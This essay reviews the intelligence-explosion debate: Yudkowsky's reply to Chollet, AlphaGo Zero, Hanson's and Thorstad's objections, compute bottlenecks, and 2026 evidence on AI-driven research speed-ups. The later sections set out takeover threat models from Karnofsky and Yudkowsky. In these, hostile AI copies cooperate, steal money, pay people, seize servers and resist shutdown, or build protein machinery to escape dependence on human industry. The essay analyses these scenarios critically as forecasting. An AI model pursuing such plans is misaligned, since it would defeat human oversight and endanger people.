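Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), he answered Chollet's essay almost line by line. He wrote that he was testing Chollet's reasoning, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

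For the first premise, Chollet relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when one averages over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than one that always predicts 73%. People are more general still, since they notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule misses. All of these methods work only because, in our world, the past has some bearing on the future.

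The coin example answers the objection based on the theorem, but it doesn't show how much experience a general mind would need in each new situation. Yudkowsky replies only that nobody has shown the amount to be large. Chollet later came closer to treating generality as a matter of degree. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks.

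In support of the second premise, Chollet points out that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky replies that humans evolved with other people around, so there was no selection pressure to make innate what children could learn from others. An engineer can supply the same knowledge in another form. This reply has become more convincing since 2017, because language models are now trained on a great deal of what people have written.

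He answers the third premise by arguing that people are too alike for their differences to reveal much about the limits of intelligence. Albert Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. People reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzees couldn't build rockets. Vinding's doubts about the chimpanzee analogy don't affect this point, which is only that the range of ability within one species doesn't show the limit for all minds.

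Yudkowsky generalizes the fourth premise into the rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has after great effort. The rule has been false at least since 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Chollet must therefore explain why designing AI differs from playing chess. The record of failures he cites is also weaker evidence than it looks, since almost all of those billions of people lived before computers and never tried to design AI.

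Yudkowsky adds that people in groups combine their thinking inefficiently because speech carries so little information between brains. His example is Kasparov's win over the World Team, but that game was close, and the experiments on process loss are better evidence.

Yudkowsky rejects the fifth premise by pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially. That refutes Chollet's claim that no complex system can grow this way, but not the narrower claim that science needs more and more people to keep up its pace. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science hasn't sped up lately, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect inside a single machine. He offers little support for that explanation.

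### Three days of Go

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced a month before Chollet's essay appeared. People have played Go for more than 2,500 years and have passed on what they learned through teachers, books and records of games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, unlike the earlier AlphaGo, which studied the games of human experts before beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

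*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) explains how it learned. A neural network looks at the board and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. At the start, both are practically random. The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It plays against itself, and before each move it uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations.
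2. It chooses among the moves that the search favored, which are usually better than those the network would have picked unaided.
3. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The better network makes the next search better.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, running on four specialised chips to its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later preferred some variations of its own. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. It predicted their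 moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Someone who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. Humanity has played many more, but each player has learned from only a tiny part of that experience, whereas every game AlphaGo Zero played could contribute to its network.

AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the rule that no single system can surpass civilization at a task. But it didn't design a successor. People wrote its learning procedure, and it improved only its own weights. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and treats the program as evidence of how fast ability can grow, whether or not a machine redesigns itself.

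### From Go to science and engineering

Go has exact rules, every game has a definite result, and a computer can play it millions of times. Engineers can't test bridge designs by building millions of bridges. Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky for years, argued in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* (2017) that computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. Together, those tools had not produced anything like general intelligence, and he saw little reason to think that one more would change that.

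Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and other problems. He argues that civilization also taught itself by a kind of self-play, because "we didn't learn from aliens." That is true, but real-world tests, such as drug trials, are often slow.

Mathematics turned out to resemble Go. A proof checker gives a definite answer, and AI systems have used such feedback to settle questions that were open for decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

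Patel accepts Ord's point but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, which takes more than settling a long list of conjectures, whereas AI companies want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. If so, patiently connecting existing ideas might produce a lot of progress.

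Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define the score. She thinks most of the work is in turning a vague goal into a number that a system can't game. Max Farrens reads out her objection in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel replies that researchers already have a good score in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He adds that methods invented for one task often work for others, as when the transformer spread from translation to images.

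Patel is probably right that AI research is more like Go than medicine is, but the two failed attempts described earlier suggest that having a score isn't enough to automate AI research.

### Growth from many small innovations

Hanson had set out a broader case against a sudden takeoff in 2008, in a debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that growth comes mostly from many small innovations scattered across the economy, so no small group can find enough of them to outgrow everyone else. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. The team produced the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never outpaced the rest of the world. Other organizations adopted its ideas and added their own.

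Suppose a thousand small innovations could each make a technology 1% more efficient. Together they would multiply its efficiency by 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. A company that cut itself off from other companies' innovations and found only ten itself would gain about 10% and fall far behind.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that once machines can do nearly all human work, the world economy might double in between a week and a month. His argument concerns who grows, and he expected the growth to be widely shared.

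One possible reply is that a single company running millions of AI researchers could look for all thousand innovations itself, whereas Engelbart had a few dozen colleagues. Computing power may also become more concentrated. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects those two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. They would still need innovations in power stations, chip factories and laboratories that other people own.

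### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

More recently, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out how much growth this requires. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

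Fast growth also tends to end. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argues that artificial researchers would have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

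Diminishing returns don't have to prevent an explosion, however, because the number of researchers would also grow. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. The doublings would keep getting shorter until something else stopped them. If each doubling instead takes 3 times as much research as the one before, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if this multiplier is below 2, and Thorstad's drug figures can't show whether it is for AI research.

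He also argues that bottlenecks would slow the process. If nine-tenths of a computation can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Chollet makes a similar point in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an extract from a later interview. He calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

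For AI research, the likeliest bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI researchers multiplies progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings now take 12, 12.3 and 12.6 months instead of 12, 9 and 6.75. The ideas are no harder to find than before, but the explosion has gone. (If better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, some of it comes back.)

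In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have ordinary computers. He guessed that progress would be 50 times faster. The formula gives 1,000^0.55, or about 45 times. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, as Thorstad assumes, progress would be less than 10 times faster. Which estimate is closer depends on whether researchers can work around the slow part, such as by running many small experiments instead of a few large ones.

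Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. Chess ratings, for example, rise by a steady number of points. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale, since every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. He challenged his opponents to name a measure of ability that has consistently grown exponentially. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed one a year later in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measured the length of software tasks by how long they take people, and found that the length AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That meets the challenge for software, though not for intelligence in general.

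Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a short burst. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Ten years of AI progress in a single year would fall short of the singularity he describes, but could still leave people unable to keep up.

### What a machine would have to beat

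Much of the disagreement comes from treating three thresholds as one. A machine might outperform civilization at everything, outperform it at one decisive task such as AI research, or work within it faster than people do.

| Claim about the future | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| A machine keeps improving without any human industry | Match civilization at nearly everything, including mining, power and chipmaking |
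| AI progress speeds up sharply on existing chips | Outdo the people who now do AI research |
| Science and the economy speed up | Work as additional, faster researchers and employees |
| AI overpowers humanity | Act together in very large numbers, and keep its chips running |

An intelligence explosion doesn't require a single machine to beat civilization at everything, though Chollet's premises give good reasons to doubt that one soon will. Civilization has already produced the chips, the data and the mathematics, and only thousands of people work on turning these into better models. A machine that outdid those researchers could keep using everything else civilization provides, just as they do.

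Joining civilization as a faster participant requires even less of an AI. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence. But he disagrees that progress is linear, because scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones. He also thinks that simulating a larger, faster population of average humans would speed up discovery. On that view, a machine no more capable than an average person could still speed up progress if there were enough copies of it.

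Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied similar reasoning to conflict in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. In his view, copies that shared a hostile aim would put humanity in serious danger even if none was cleverer than a person.

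Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies running for a year on the computing used for training is plausible if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 a second, since a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. Recent training has used far less computing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even if a copy needs only 10^13 operations a second, 10^26 operations would run only about 300,000 copies for a year. Running several hundred million copies at Karnofsky's 10^14 would take about all the AI chips that were running in the world at the end of 2025.

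The copies would also have to cooperate, which the agents on Moltbook mostly failed to do without anyone to organise them. And people would have AI systems on their side, unless those systems joined the others.

### Power, factories and laboratories

Even a hostile population of AI systems would depend on people to keep its hardware running. If those 16 million chips were all Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, they would need about 11 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of eleven large nuclear reactors. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and operate the factories that make new chips. Thorstad lists mines, factories and energy among the things nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

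Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that a sufficiently capable machine could learn to design proteins and use them to build its own biological machinery, after which it would hardly need human industry. Scientists now use AI to design proteins, but no one has made anything with these proteins that could replace a chip factory, and someone would have to do laboratory work to find out how.

Karnofsky answers that AI systems could, without any new technology, earn or steal money, pay people to help them and get control of servers somewhere safe. People can cut off the power only if they notice the danger in time and agree to act, and that gets harder as hospitals and banks come to depend on the same systems. AI's need for infrastructure is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine could soon do without people, but a weaker reason to think that people would stay in control.

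AI can also progress quickly without new infrastructure, on the chips that already exist. McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms rather than more computing power, and that progress might speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research. He still called computing power an important foundation for AI research.

### The dispute at the end of 2026

In 2017 this argument was about machines that didn't exist. AI companies now have measurements, but outsiders can see only some of them. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and, as Patel reports, concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much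 of it had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli cites METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up and argues that this is too high. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a different explanation. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first jump, because they weren't good enough yet, so the second may also come from reasoning training that Anthropic adopted later.

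That explanation doesn't easily account for a third piece of evidence. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to reason through problems. Something else must have improved. It could be the algorithms, the data or the amount of computing power, and the loss figures alone don't show which.

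Kaplan takes the possibility of runaway improvement seriously and argues that companies must avoid it unless humans oversee it. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies hold back at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

The open question is how far software can improve on a fixed supply of chips. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so part of the past progress in software may have come from the growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion. He thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how often companies measure their progress, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle it.

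Forecasts differ mostly on this point. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of such an explosion on fixed computing power within three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to a superintelligence able to overthrow the government.

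In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that aims to create AGI capable of invention. This is consistent with his essay, which allowed for machines more intelligent than a person and denied only that one of them would set off an intelligence explosion. Erdil also doubts that an explosion will happen, and both expect some other part of the system to hold progress back. But Erdil treats this as a question about how much computing power research needs, and he still gives an explosion a chance of up to one in five.
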